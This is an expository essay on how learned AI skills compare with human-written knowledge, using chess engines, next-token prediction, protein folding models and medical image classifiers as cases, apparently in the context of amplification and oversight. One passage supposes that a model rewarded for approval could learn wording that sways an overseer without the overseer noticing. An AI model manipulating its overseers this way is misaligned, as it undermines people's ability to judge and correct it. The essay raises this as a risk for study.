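The rules that the network replaced were strong. Stockfish 11 was the last release before the network, and its developers estimated that it could hold its own against the human world champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing against itself, had beaten an earlier Stockfish, but Stockfish 11 was 150 Elo stronger than that version. In October 2019, less than a year before the switch, Stockfish also beat a descendant of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, in the final of a leading engine tournament. Hand-written rules with a very fast search could still defeat a learned evaluation with a slower search.

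How much of the strength of AlphaZero and Leela is learned judgement, and how much is search? Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a tournament that included versions of both programs with the search switched off. Their ratings were:

| | AlphaZero | Leela Chess Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Network that proposes moves, alone | 1777 | 2292 |
| Network that judges positions, alone | 1992 | 2418 |
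| Both, with a 400-step search | 2470 | 2858 |

Deeper search improves play further. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program whose rating rises from 1,658 with no search to 3,251 with 100,000 search steps per move.

Ruoss and colleagues also tried to train a network to reproduce the results of search without searching. They took positions from ten million human games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. This gave 15.3 billion estimates, which a single copy of the engine would have needed about 24 years to produce. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict those estimates. To play, it scores every legal move once and picks the one with the highest score, without considering the opponent's replies. Almost every game soon reaches positions that have never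 occurred before, so the model can't be relying on memory alone.

In fast online games this model reached a rating of 2895 against people, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because people resign lost games that a program would play on, because programs punish the model's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and because ratings from the two groups may not be comparable. When the model's five best moves all seemed certain to win, Stockfish checked them and chose among them, because otherwise the model sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because nobody has tested them in slow games. Apart from online blitz, the only record they found was a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100.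 The network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) beat a player of about that strength 5–0.

The strongest engines still combine a learned evaluation with search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites an April 2026 rating list with Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new network design added over 100 Elo to Leela and led it to win tournaments against Stockfish. In September 2026, Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 Elo over its predecessor. Elo measures only differences within one pool of players, so none of these figures is comparable to the 2895 from online blitz.

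### What the gap measures

The hand-written evaluation was itself partly learned. People chose the concepts, and the numbers were then adjusted using the results of games, much as in the tic-tac-toe example. The 250 Elo gap therefore doesn't measure the part of chess knowledge that people cannot put into words. A version whose numbers came from reasoning alone would presumably have been weaker, so in this respect the gap understates what learning contributes.

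In another respect, the match overstates how far human deliberation falls short of machine learning. The rules had to run millions of times per second, and the project accepts complicated additions only if they bring a large benefit. A strong player who studies one position for an hour can explain many things about it that would never have fitted into such a formula. The match therefore compared two kinds of quick judgement, neither of which resembles the unlimited deliberation that amplification assumes.

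The figure of 250 also compares a network that people kept improving with rules that nobody had changed since 2020. In a forum thread called *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, one user estimated that Stockfish 16 with its network switched off was only 30 to 40 Elo stronger in blitz than the last version before the network was added. The 2020 matches are a better test of the rules at their best. Experts had worked on those rules for more than a decade, with fast and exact feedback on every idea, and one of the first networks that volunteers had trained for the engine beat the rules by about 90 Elo.

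More computation could make up for worse knowledge. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, the last tenfold increase in search added 137 Elo. If the hand-written Stockfish gained at that rate, it would need roughly 70 times as much search to recover 250 Elo. This is a rough estimate, because the two programs search differently. But a method that needs 70 times the resources is not competitive in the sense that amplification requires.

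The way the first networks learned is more encouraging for amplification. They trained on millions of positions, each with the value that Stockfish gave it after a search of moderate depth. As Ruoss and colleagues point out, those values came from an earlier Stockfish that used human chess heuristics. So people wrote down what they knew, search improved on it, and a network learned to give the improved answer immediately. This is amplification followed by distillation, and the result beat the heuristics it started from. Those heuristics and the rules of chess already determined the values the network was learning to predict, even though nobody could have written down a formula for them. However, as with AlphaGo Zero, playing games could show whether the result was better. More recent networks learned from a different source: Stockfish 18's training used over 100 billion positions evaluated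 by Leela, which learned from self-play.

People still have useful ideas about which inputs to give a chess network, although training determines how much each one matters. Stockfish 18 became more accurate when developers gave its network inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns.

### Human concepts inside the networks

The gap would be less of a problem for an overseer if networks had only learned better numbers for concepts that people already use. Researchers test for this with probes, which are simple classifiers that take the activity of one layer of a network as input and predict whether a concept, such as control of the centre, applies to the position. If a probe succeeds on positions it was not trained on, the layer carries information about the concept.

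McGrath and colleagues (2022) probed AlphaZero, which learned through self-play and never saw a human game, so it could not have copied human concepts. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), they tracked many concepts through the network's layers and over the course of training, and found human concepts there. For example, the bishop pair (the advantage of having both bishops) shows up most clearly late in training and in the middle to late layers.

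The results are less reassuring for the searchless transformer that Ruoss and colleagues built. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, used expert-labelled positions to probe it for six concepts, including knight outposts and open files. Their best probes were up to 85% accurate in the early layers, but by layer 15 accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%, when guessing would score 50% if half the positions showed the concept.

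They also collected 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting position, which makes memorised openings useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on these positions. The paper describes the drop as 10–20%, but its figures show losses of 1 to 12 percentage points, depending on the concept and the type of probe.

Lomasov and colleagues go beyond the evidence when they conclude that the network's representations become alien as they become better at winning games. The last layers have to produce a single estimate of how good a move is, and once the network has factored a knight outpost into that estimate, it no longer needs to represent the outpost separately. A probe also detects only whether information is present, so a high score in an early layer doesn't prove that the network uses the concept. And probes can find only concepts that somebody thought to look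 for. The later attempt to teach AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters needed other methods, because its aim was to find ideas that people did not have.

Even where people can read a network's intermediate work, its final answer may not follow from it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines a network from the Leela project that has learned to look ahead. Miłosz and colleagues report that, in tactical puzzles with one winning move, the middle layers often find the move but the final layer replaces it with a safer one. Intervening on the network's activity reversed most of these errors. When the larger network that Miłosz and colleagues studied failed a puzzle, the winning move was its second choice 71% of the time. Someone who saw only the moves would underestimate what such a network had computed.

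### Predicting the next word

In chess, people had decades to write down what they knew. For text, we can compare language models and people more directly, on the same task. A language model learns mostly by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people do this.

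Sixty participants worked through random passages from web pages, guessing the next token at each point and then seeing the right answer. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, got 56% right on the same text, and a model about a thousandth of its size outscored every participant.

A single best guess doesn't show how confident a predictor is, so a second experiment estimated probabilities. People can't assign a probability to each of 50,000 possible tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues asked 54 participants to compare two at a time. Suppose the true next word is "mat", and a participant thinks "floor" is half as likely, "sofa" is a quarter as likely, and nothing else is plausible. Their probability for "mat" is then 1/(1 + ½ + ¼), or about 57%. They used a small language model to select the alternatives, and combined the answers to estimate how well people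 predict text. People again did worse than small models. This result is less secure than the first, because participants could choose from only eleven levels of confidence, some found the scoring confusing, and the method heavily penalises poor calibration.

One objection is that the participants had used language all their lives but had never practised guessing tokens, the task the models were trained on. Practice made no visible difference in the experiment, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%. But a few hours of practice is far less than a model's training. The way the models split words may also have made the task harder for people. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably, though they could not tell whether this was because the filter removed unfamiliar word fragments or because it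 removed rare names that models predict better than people do.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may predict better than people simply because they store more general knowledge, and that a model can predict well yet plan poorly. Shlegeris and colleagues note that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. That is why people could write more coherently than GPT-2 but predict worse.

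Participants in the experiment also had to guess without a search engine, a collection of texts to consult or colleagues to divide the work. With that help, people could count how often each word follows a given phrase and would surely score higher, though how much higher is unknown. The results show that unaided people lack a skill that even small models have, but they leave open whether deliberation could recover it.

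### When the helpers are language models

Anyone building an amplification system today would start with a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, instead of one that answers at random. In theory, an obstruction stops a process whose starting policy is not yet past it. A language model may already be past it, because it has skills that no amount of splitting questions would have produced. The process could then reach answers that the person and their copies could not, which would make it more competitive.

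The same head start weakens the case for trusting the result. In HCH, every answer to a sub-question comes from a person, so a reader with enough time could follow each one, but a language model's answer may rest partly on patterns in text that the reader has never noticed. Shlegeris and colleagues warn interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, to expect a language model to know more about a text than they do. The same warning applies to an overseer who reads a helper's answers.

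A model that predicts text better than people do may also predict what a person will write, and so learn which wording makes them approve of a transit plan, even if they would deny that the wording influenced them. Training that rewards approval would encourage the model to use that knowledge, and the person can't correct for a weakness they are unaware of. The experiments did not test this, but it requires only the kind of skill they measured.

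These results don't make the helper a faithful copy of the person. GPT-3 still predicted the wrong token 44% of the time, and a model can beat people on average while making mistakes that no person would make. As Yudkowsky remarked, perfect imitation is harder than outperforming someone, so a language model can predict human writing better than people do and still fail to answer as the person would have.

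## Blind tests and perturbation studies: protein structure

Protein folding resembles chess in that it follows simple rules whose consequences nobody can work out in full. A protein is a chain of amino acids, often hundreds long, made from twenty common kinds. Most chains fold into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. The shape follows from physics, but the programs that predict it best are neural networks that learned from examples. Researchers had worked out one of the main principles behind such predictions before the networks existed, so we can use protein folding to ask which parts of a learned skill people could reach by reasoning.

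### What physics determines

According to Anfinsen's dogma, a protein folds into the shape with the lowest free energy, a quantity that depends on the forces between its atoms and on temperature. The amino acid sequence and the laws of physics should therefore be enough to predict the shape. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, describe two obstacles. It is hard to write an energy formula that is both accurate and quick to compute, and even with a perfect formula there are far too many shapes to search. If each of the 99 links in a chain of 100 amino acids could take only three positions, there would be 3⁹⁹ shapes, or about 10⁴⁷.

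A real protein doesn't try every shape, so one could instead simulate how its atoms move as it folds. Such simulations usually advance by about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) at a time. Simulating one millisecond therefore takes about 500 billion steps, and each step requires calculating the forces on every atom, including those in the surrounding water. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the physical approach as very appealing in theory but highly challenging even for proteins of moderate size.

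Rosetta, a long-established program, searches for protein shapes that score well on a hand-designed energy formula, the counterpart of Stockfish's hand-written evaluation. *Starting at Go*, a history of the field, dates the turn away from physics to around 2010, when researchers increasingly adopted statistical methods that borrow from biology.

### Evidence from related proteins

Human and horse haemoglobin descend from a common ancestor and have almost the same shape, although many of their amino acids differ. Comparing related proteins like these can show which parts of a protein touch. Suppose two amino acids are far apart along the chain but touch in the folded protein, where the positive charge of one attracts the negative charge of the other. If a mutation makes the positive one negative, the two repel and the protein may work less well. A second mutation that makes the other one positive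 restores the attraction, so natural selection tends to favour it. Over millions of years, positions that touch therefore tend to change together.

To look for such pairs, biologists write related sequences under one another so that corresponding positions share a column. They call the result a multiple sequence alignment. Here is an invented one, in which K is an amino acid with a positive charge, E has a negative charge, and G, L and V have none:

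| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | G | K | L | E |
| Species B | G | K | V | E |
| Species C | G | E | L | K |
| Species D | G | E | V | K |

Positions 2 and 4 always change together. We can measure this with mutual information, the amount that knowing one position tells us about another:

I = Σ p(a,b) log₂ [p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b))],

where p(a,b) is the share of sequences with amino acid a at one position and b at the other. For positions 2 and 4, the pairs K–E and E–K each have a share of ½, and each letter alone also has a share of ½. Each pair contributes ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = ½, so the total is 1 bit. For positions 2 and 3, all four combinations have a share of ¼, every logarithm is zero, and the total is 0. We would guess that positions 2 and 4 touch. With only four sequences, though, A and B might simply be close relatives that inherited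 both letters, so real analyses use hundreds or thousands.

Two positions can also vary together without touching. If position i touches j, and j touches k, then i and k will be correlated even if they are far apart. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 for each touching pair and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for i and k. The partial correlation between i and k, which removes the influence of j, has the numerator 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0, so their apparent link disappears. The partial correlation between i and j, with k's influence removed, is still about 0.62.

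Direct coupling analysis, which Morcos and colleagues applied to many protein families in 2011, makes this correction for all positions at once. It assigns each possible sequence a₁, a₂, …, a_L a probability

P = (1/Z) exp[Σ hᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ Jᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)].

The numbers h describe how common each amino acid is at each position, the couplings J describe which amino acids tend to occur together at each pair of positions, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A computer chooses h and J to fit the alignment, and the pairs of positions with the largest couplings are the likely contacts. Programs such as Rosetta can then look for a shape consistent with those contacts. *Foundation models in molecular biology* describes this combination as the dominant approach before neural networks learned the whole task.

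People therefore reached this part of the skill by deliberation. They reasoned that natural selection would leave a statistical signature, noticed that indirect links would obscure it, and derived a correction. But they did not work out the couplings by reasoning. A protein with 256 positions has 32,640 pairs of positions, each with 400 combinations of amino acids, which makes about 13 million couplings. Each coupling has a clear meaning, unlike most weights in a neural network, but nobody could remember them all.

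### AlphaFold and the blind tests

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind completed in 2020, takes an alignment as input and predicts the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen. The network keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another with an entry for every pair of positions, and 48 successive blocks of calculation pass information between the two. Jumper and colleagues designed some of these calculations around triangles, because the distance from A to C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Another part of the network then places each amino acid in space.

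The designers built in co-evolution and geometry, but training determined how the network uses them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that AlphaFold 2 does not derive a structure from any compact symbolic theory of folding. Known physics played a small part at the end, when a standard formula for the forces between atoms removed impossible bond lengths and overlapping atoms from the finished structure. This step did not make the predictions more accurate.

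AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures. Jumper and colleagues then used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on these and the experimental structures. The new network was considerably more accurate. As in amplification, a model's outputs helped to train its successor, but here the experimental structures provided an outside standard.

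The main test of such programs is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since 1994. Experimenters supply the sequence of a protein whose structure they are about to determine, research groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental result. The structures are not public when the groups make their predictions, so no program can have trained on them.

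In the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The error is the root-mean-square distance between the predicted and actual positions of the chain's backbone, measured over 95% of the amino acids. AlphaFold 2 was also accurate on a broader set of proteins, with a median error of 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 chains that entered the archive after its training data ended and had no close match in the training set.

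Progress on single proteins then slowed, partly because so little error remained. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023) found no stand-out group in 2022, when most of the leaders used AlphaFold 2 in some form and many of the top groups worked on finding more related sequences. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that in 2024 at least one entrant got the fold right for each group of targets, and that the problem was nearly solved for single domains, the compact units that make up larger proteins. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* adds that this holds mainly for proteins with at least a distant relative among the known structures, and lists the effects of single mutations among the remaining difficulties.

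Predictions of how several proteins fit together improved greatly in 2022 but remain less reliable than predictions of single proteins. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classed more than 30% of the 2024 targets as highly challenging, and each group predicted only about a quarter of those correctly. Antibodies bound to the molecules they recognize were especially hard to predict. An antibody develops within one person's lifetime, so there is no long evolutionary record of the two surfaces changing together.

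CASP (2026) designed its latest round around such weaknesses, with targets including antibodies, RNA, drug-like molecules and proteins with few known relatives. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, 毛 and 杨 (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's program, EnsembleFold, gathers additional evolutionary information, runs several prediction engines and selects among their results. A first place doesn't show how close the predictions came to the real structures, but the method suggests that related sequences are still worth collecting.

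Other current models don't need an alignment for each prediction. ESMFold, for example, instead uses a language model trained on a vast number of protein sequences, and it has produced structures for more than 600 million proteins from environmental samples. ESMFold's successor, ESMFold2, has generated an even larger open atlas, according to *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026).

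### What remains without the alignment

AlphaFold mostly needs related sequences to predict structures well. It should not need them if it had learned to compute folding from physics. Roney and Ovchinnikov gave it single sequences from a standard set of 133 proteins, with no alignment and no similar structure to start from. The predictions had an average TM score of 0.408, where 1 is a perfect match. Alignments help even where they should contain little direct evidence of contact. *Evaluation of AlphaFold antibody–antigen modeling with implications for improving predictive accuracy* found a notable loss of accuracy without them.

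Roney and Ovchinnikov suspected that AlphaFold had nevertheless learned something close to an energy formula and needed the alignment only to find the right region to search, like a chess program that evaluates positions well but searches poorly. AlphaFold can take known structures as templates, so they tested this by supplying a candidate structure as a template for the target sequence. They first removed the candidate's own sequence and most of its side chains, the parts that differ from one amino acid to another. AlphaFold then produced a structure and two measures of confidence. They scored each candidate by multiplying the two measures together and by the similarity between the candidate and AlphaFold's output. If their theory was right, more accurate candidates should get higher scores.

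The 133 proteins had thousands of candidates each. The rank correlation between the score and the candidates' true quality averaged 0.925, where 1 means a perfect ordering. DeepAccNet, a network for judging candidate structures, reached 0.831, and Rosetta's hand-designed formula 0.760. AlphaFold also outperformed every dedicated method from CASP's 2020 round at choosing among 150 candidates per protein.

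The hand-designed formula came closer to AlphaFold when the task was only to pick the best candidate. Its choices had an average TM score of 0.901, compared with 0.933 for AlphaFold's. When many candidates are nearly right, an imperfect formula can rank most of them wrongly and still choose a good one. So people had written down much, but not all, of what this narrower task requires.

If AlphaFold's predictions are limited by search rather than by its ability to score structures, more search should improve them. Roney and Ovchinnikov used one copy of the network to generate structures and another to score them, and repeatedly adjusted the generator's input to raise the score. Without any alignment, this improved the TM score by more than 0.1 for 50 of 123 proteins. Other runs got stuck on poor structures.

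They use "energy" loosely, to mean a score that is best near the true structure. A later study, *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins*, examined how AlphaFold's scores relate to how strongly proteins bind. It too found evidence of a learned energy function, but considered it unlikely to resemble the natural one except near the minima. Such a function could recognise a well-folded protein without being able to predict how an unfolded one would behave.

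*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, December 2026) comes closer to testing what deliberation with tools can achieve. It measured how well coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs, predict protein structures. The agents did reasonably well when they could consult databases of sequences and structures, but much worse when they could not. They were also barely better than chance at choosing among their own attempts. The agents seem to lack much of the judgement that AlphaFold acquired in training, even though they know the textbook physics and can program. However, they worked under fixed time limits, and a patient group of people might do better.

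### What protein language models store

ESM-2, the language model inside ESMFold, learned by filling in hidden amino acids in single sequences. Because it can help predict a structure without an alignment, some researchers wondered whether it had learned the physics of folding. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) tested this against two other explanations. The model might store a separate set of couplings for each protein family, or couplings between short segments that occur in many families.

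The study began with 18 protein variants that lack a piece from the middle of a folded region. One is a variant of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, without two of its helices. AlphaFold 2, ESMFold and a third program all predicted that the rest of the protein would keep its usual shape, to within about one ångström. But that shape would expose water-repelling amino acids that the missing helices normally cover, so a real chain would probably not fold that way. Nobody had determined the variants' actual shapes, so this objection to the predictions rests on chemical reasoning. Earlier work had also found that ESM-2 is more accurate for proteins with many relatives in its training data, which would be strange if it computed the physics of folding.

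Zhang and colleagues then extracted couplings from ESM-2. They replaced each amino acid in a sequence with each of the twenty kinds in turn and recorded how the model's predictions changed at every position. This procedure recovers the couplings of an ordinary coupling model exactly, so the researchers could compare ESM-2 directly with the older statistics.

Researchers took the strongest predicted contacts between distant positions in 1,431 proteins and checked them against the known structures. A simple model that inverts the table of covariances, much as in the partial correlation above, was right 67% of the time. The couplings from ESM-2 were right 80% of the time, and a component trained on known contacts reached 87%. Larger versions of ESM-2 had couplings more like those of the simple model. Every protein in the test came from a family with more than 1,000 aligned sequences, which favours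 the simple model. The difference might be larger for families with few known members.

To find out how much of a protein's sequence ESM-2 needs to predict contacts, Zhang and colleagues hid everything except two segments of 11 amino acids that touch in the folded structure, then gradually revealed more. For segments close together in the sequence, the model recovered half of the contacts after they revealed about 16 neighbouring amino acids on each side. Revealing the same number at random places was only about a third as effective. The change was often abrupt. In one starch-binding protein, the model predicted no contact between two helices with 13 neighbours visible on each side and the complete contact with 14. This suggests that the model detects a pair of segments it has learned and retrieves how they fit together. Zhang and colleagues don't rule out that it has also learned some whole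 folds, but it doesn't need them to predict contacts.

They also estimated how much a model would need to store. A full list of couplings for the roughly 20,000 known protein families would contain about 261 billion numbers. If each position has only about four contacts that matter, 4 billion would be enough. ESM-2 improves little beyond about 3 billion weights. The agreement may be partly luck, but it fits the idea that the model compresses a very large table by reusing segments that many families share.

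Researchers have recovered some of the networks' method as well as the statistics they learned. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, studied ESMFold and two other structure predictors. They took internal activity from a run on a protein containing a hairpin (a chain that doubles back on itself), copied it into a run on a protein containing a helix, and checked whether the output became a hairpin. This worked in the early blocks when they copied the information about individual amino acids, and in the later blocks when they copied the information about pairs of amino acids. Adjusting the features that represent charge and distance also changed the predicted shape in the expected way.

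These experiments intervene on the network, so they show that it uses the information, which the probes of chess networks could not show. They also reveal a familiar idea, charge, which explained why positions 2 and 4 changed together in the example above. But an outline of two stages doesn't let anyone predict a fold with pencil and paper, because that still requires the long table of statistics.

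### Altered binding sites

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the structures of a protein and a smaller molecule, or ligand, together. In a standard test that doesn't specify the pocket, AlphaFold 3 places the ligand within 2 ångströms of its true position for about 81% of complexes, compared with 38% for the previous best method. When the test specifies the pocket, AlphaFold 3 scores over 93%, and a traditional program that uses physical formulas scores about 60%.

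Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, asked what happens when someone destroys the pocket. They used CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. AlphaFold 3 placed the ATP within 0.2 ångströms of its true position. Masters and colleagues then replaced the 11 amino acids that hold it in place, in three ways:

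- with glycine, which has almost no side chain, so the usual attractions disappear
- with phenylalanine, which is bulky and water-repelling, so the pocket fills up
- with whichever amino acid differed most from the original in size and polarity

All four models kept the ATP in the same position after the glycine change. After the phenylalanine change, two left it entirely inside the blocked pocket, and the others moved it but still tended to place it at the old site. Some predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. CDK2 was in the models' training data, so the team repeated the test with MEK1, which was not. Three models again barely moved the ligand, and the fourth had failed even with the unaltered protein.

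The study also applied the changes to 285 complexes, using AlphaFold 3. Among predictions with confidence scores above 80, 78% were correct before the pockets were changed. Afterward, between 42% and 52% still had the ligand in its original position, so the model often gave high confidence scores to predictions that relied on a pocket that no longer existed.

Masters and colleagues relied on physical simulations of the altered proteins to judge how wrong these predictions are. In the simulations, the ligand stayed in the unaltered CDK2 pocket 61% of the time. It never stayed with the phenylalanine or dissimilar replacements, which is strong evidence against the models' predictions. With glycine, it stayed 42% of the time because the ligand could attach to the backbone of the chain, so the glycine result is weak evidence that the models ignore physics.

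The results were more mixed when the team changed the ligand. As they added up to six small chemical groups to a glucose molecule, removing its ability to form the usual bonds, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of the pocket. Another model, Chai-1, moved it out after the first addition, though in the simulations the molecule was still bound 81% of the time at that point and 6% of the time after the second. The models have evidently learned something about which molecules fit, even if their predictions often don't change in physically realistic ways.

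Masters and colleagues offer a simple explanation for why the predictions failed to respond to the altered pockets. Changing a few amino acids hardly affects a search for related sequences, so the model receives almost the same alignment as before. The related proteins still have intact pockets, and the model bases its prediction on them. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, from June 2026, describes the same failure to respond to mutations when models predict the structures of proteins alone.

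Natural proteins that switch between two folds cause similar trouble. A review called *AlphaFold3* describes a test on 92 of them, in which more than 280,000 predictions found the alternative fold for only seven proteins. The testers often attributed even those successes to structures the model had memorised.

### Which barriers apply

Predicting a fold from physics alone is limited by computation. The sequence contains nearly all the information needed, and HCH could in principle carry out the simulation by hand if someone supplied accurate enough formulas for the forces. Using related sequences avoids most of that computation, because natural selection has already filtered out combinations of amino acids that don't work, but it requires data. Someone with a single sequence and no database can't discover which positions have changed together, however cleverly they reason about evolution.

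Once people have the database, the remaining barrier is mostly description. The principle of co-evolution fits in a sentence, but the statistics that make it useful run to billions of numbers. AlphaFold's evaluation of candidate structures is even harder to describe, because nobody has broken it down into items with clear meanings, even as a long list. The perceptual barrier hardly matters here. A person reading thousands of aligned sequences would miss most co-evolution patterns, but could find them by counting the letters, which are all legible.

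Biologists can check a prediction against an experimentally determined structure without any explanation of how the network made it. With enough such structures, they can also learn when to trust the network. Across 10,795 chains, Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between AlphaFold's estimate of its accuracy and its actual accuracy. Biologists can use that estimate without knowing anything about couplings.

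But tests on ordinary natural proteins can't easily distinguish a network that computes forces from one that reproduces a family's usual fold, because both give the right answer when a protein resembles its relatives. Wei Dai's objection to trusting an intuition because of its track record applies here, since the record supports both hypotheses equally. The test with altered pockets does distinguish them, and researchers could design it because they already knew enough chemistry to predict what filling a pocket should do. Settling such a case by experiment requires making the altered protein and determining its structure, which can take months or years per protein.

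## Audits of medical image classifiers

Researchers who audit medical image classifiers remove or alter part of an image, such as the bones, the fine texture or a marker in the corner, and check whether the classifier still succeeds. If it fails, the part they changed probably mattered; otherwise, something else in the image must be enough. Masters and colleagues used the same method when they blocked a protein's binding pocket, but they knew from chemistry how the prediction should change. Researchers auditing image classifiers usually have no theory of what the right response would be.

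Some of the most thorough audits concern race. Radiologists had generally assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks on three large American collections of chest X-rays to predict whether patients described themselves as Asian, Black or White. The networks achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.98 on collections they had not trained on. Networks could also predict race from chest CT scans and mammograms, though somewhat less well. Gichoya and colleagues regard race as a social category rather than a biological one, which makes it harder to guess what in the body the networks might be responding to.

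In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three radiologists, each with over ten years' experience of chest imaging, to guess patients' race and sex from 480 X-rays in one of these collections. Their guesses were fairly accurate for sex but barely better than chance for race. On the same images, a probe like the ones in the chess studies reached an AUC of 0.78 for identifying Black patients, using the internal features of CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their written reports without race labels. Neither the radiologists nor the ophthalmologists who tried to tell sex from retinal photographs had practised their task, so neither result shows what specialists could learn to do.

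### Testing the obvious explanations

Groups of patients differ on average in weight, breast density, bone density and the illnesses they have, and an X-ray might reveal any of these. If a network were inferring race from one of them, a simple model that received the same fact directly should do almost as well. Gichoya and colleagues built such models and compared them with the networks:

| What the model received | AUC for race |
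|---|---|
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | at most 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build | 0.65 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Chest X-ray, from the training collection | 0.94–0.99 |

The recorded facts therefore can't be the whole explanation, but they are often crude summaries of what an image shows. Two people with the same body-mass index can carry their fat in different places, and a chest X-ray shows where. The AUC stayed between 0.92 and 0.99 when only patients with similar body-mass indexes were compared, but that comparison doesn't remove differences in where they carry fat. The networks also reached an AUC of 0.94 on patients whose X-rays were labeled "no finding", but those X-rays could still differ in ways too slight for a radiologist to report.

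One result fits less well with the conclusion that disease doesn't matter. A network trained on data in which every group had the same mix of diseases scored 0.75, compared with 0.97 for the ordinary network. The drop could come from some dependence on disease or from a smaller training set, since equalising the mix usually means discarding images.

To test whether the classifier relied on bone density, Gichoya and colleagues cut off the brightest part of the grey scale, where most of the bone appears. The AUC for Black patients stayed at 0.96 in one dataset and 0.945 in another, so the brightest pixels were not the only source of the signal. The researchers concede that they could not check whether some bone remained visible.

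### Taking the image apart

A low-pass filter keeps the broad variations in an image's brightness, which leaves a blurred outline of the body, while a high-pass filter keeps the fine ones, which leaves edges and texture. Networks trained on low-pass images did well until the blur was severe, and those trained on high-pass images did well even when the radiologists on the team couldn't tell that the picture was an X-ray. So neither the visible anatomy nor the fine texture is essential.

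Shrinking the images had surprisingly little effect. The AUC stayed above 0.95 down to 160 × 160 pixels, and the networks still beat chance at 4 × 4. Adding noise lowered the AUC to 0.74–0.80, and blurring lowered it to 0.64–0.72.

The team also divided each image into nine squares. No single square was necessary, and in most cases one square alone worked almost as well as the complete image. Heat maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a network's output, did not help locate the signal either. After the team covered the highlighted regions, the AUC was still at least 0.67.

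These tests have two limits. When researchers train a new network on altered images, its success shows that what remains of the image contains enough information, but the original network may have used something else. Removing one cue at a time can also miss cues that duplicate each other. If the network can classify an image from either of two cues, removing just one may not change its accuracy, so an auditor might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

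A signal can also be strong across a whole image but too weak to see at any one point, so a radiologist could look at such images for years without noticing it. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels that vary independently, and each is brighter on average in one group of patients by 0.02 standard deviations. A single pixel gives an AUC of 0.506, which is almost useless. When a classifier adds up all the pixels, the difference between the groups grows to 10,000 × 0.02 = 200, while the random variation grows only to √10,000 = 100. The groups are now two standard deviations apart, and the AUC is Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

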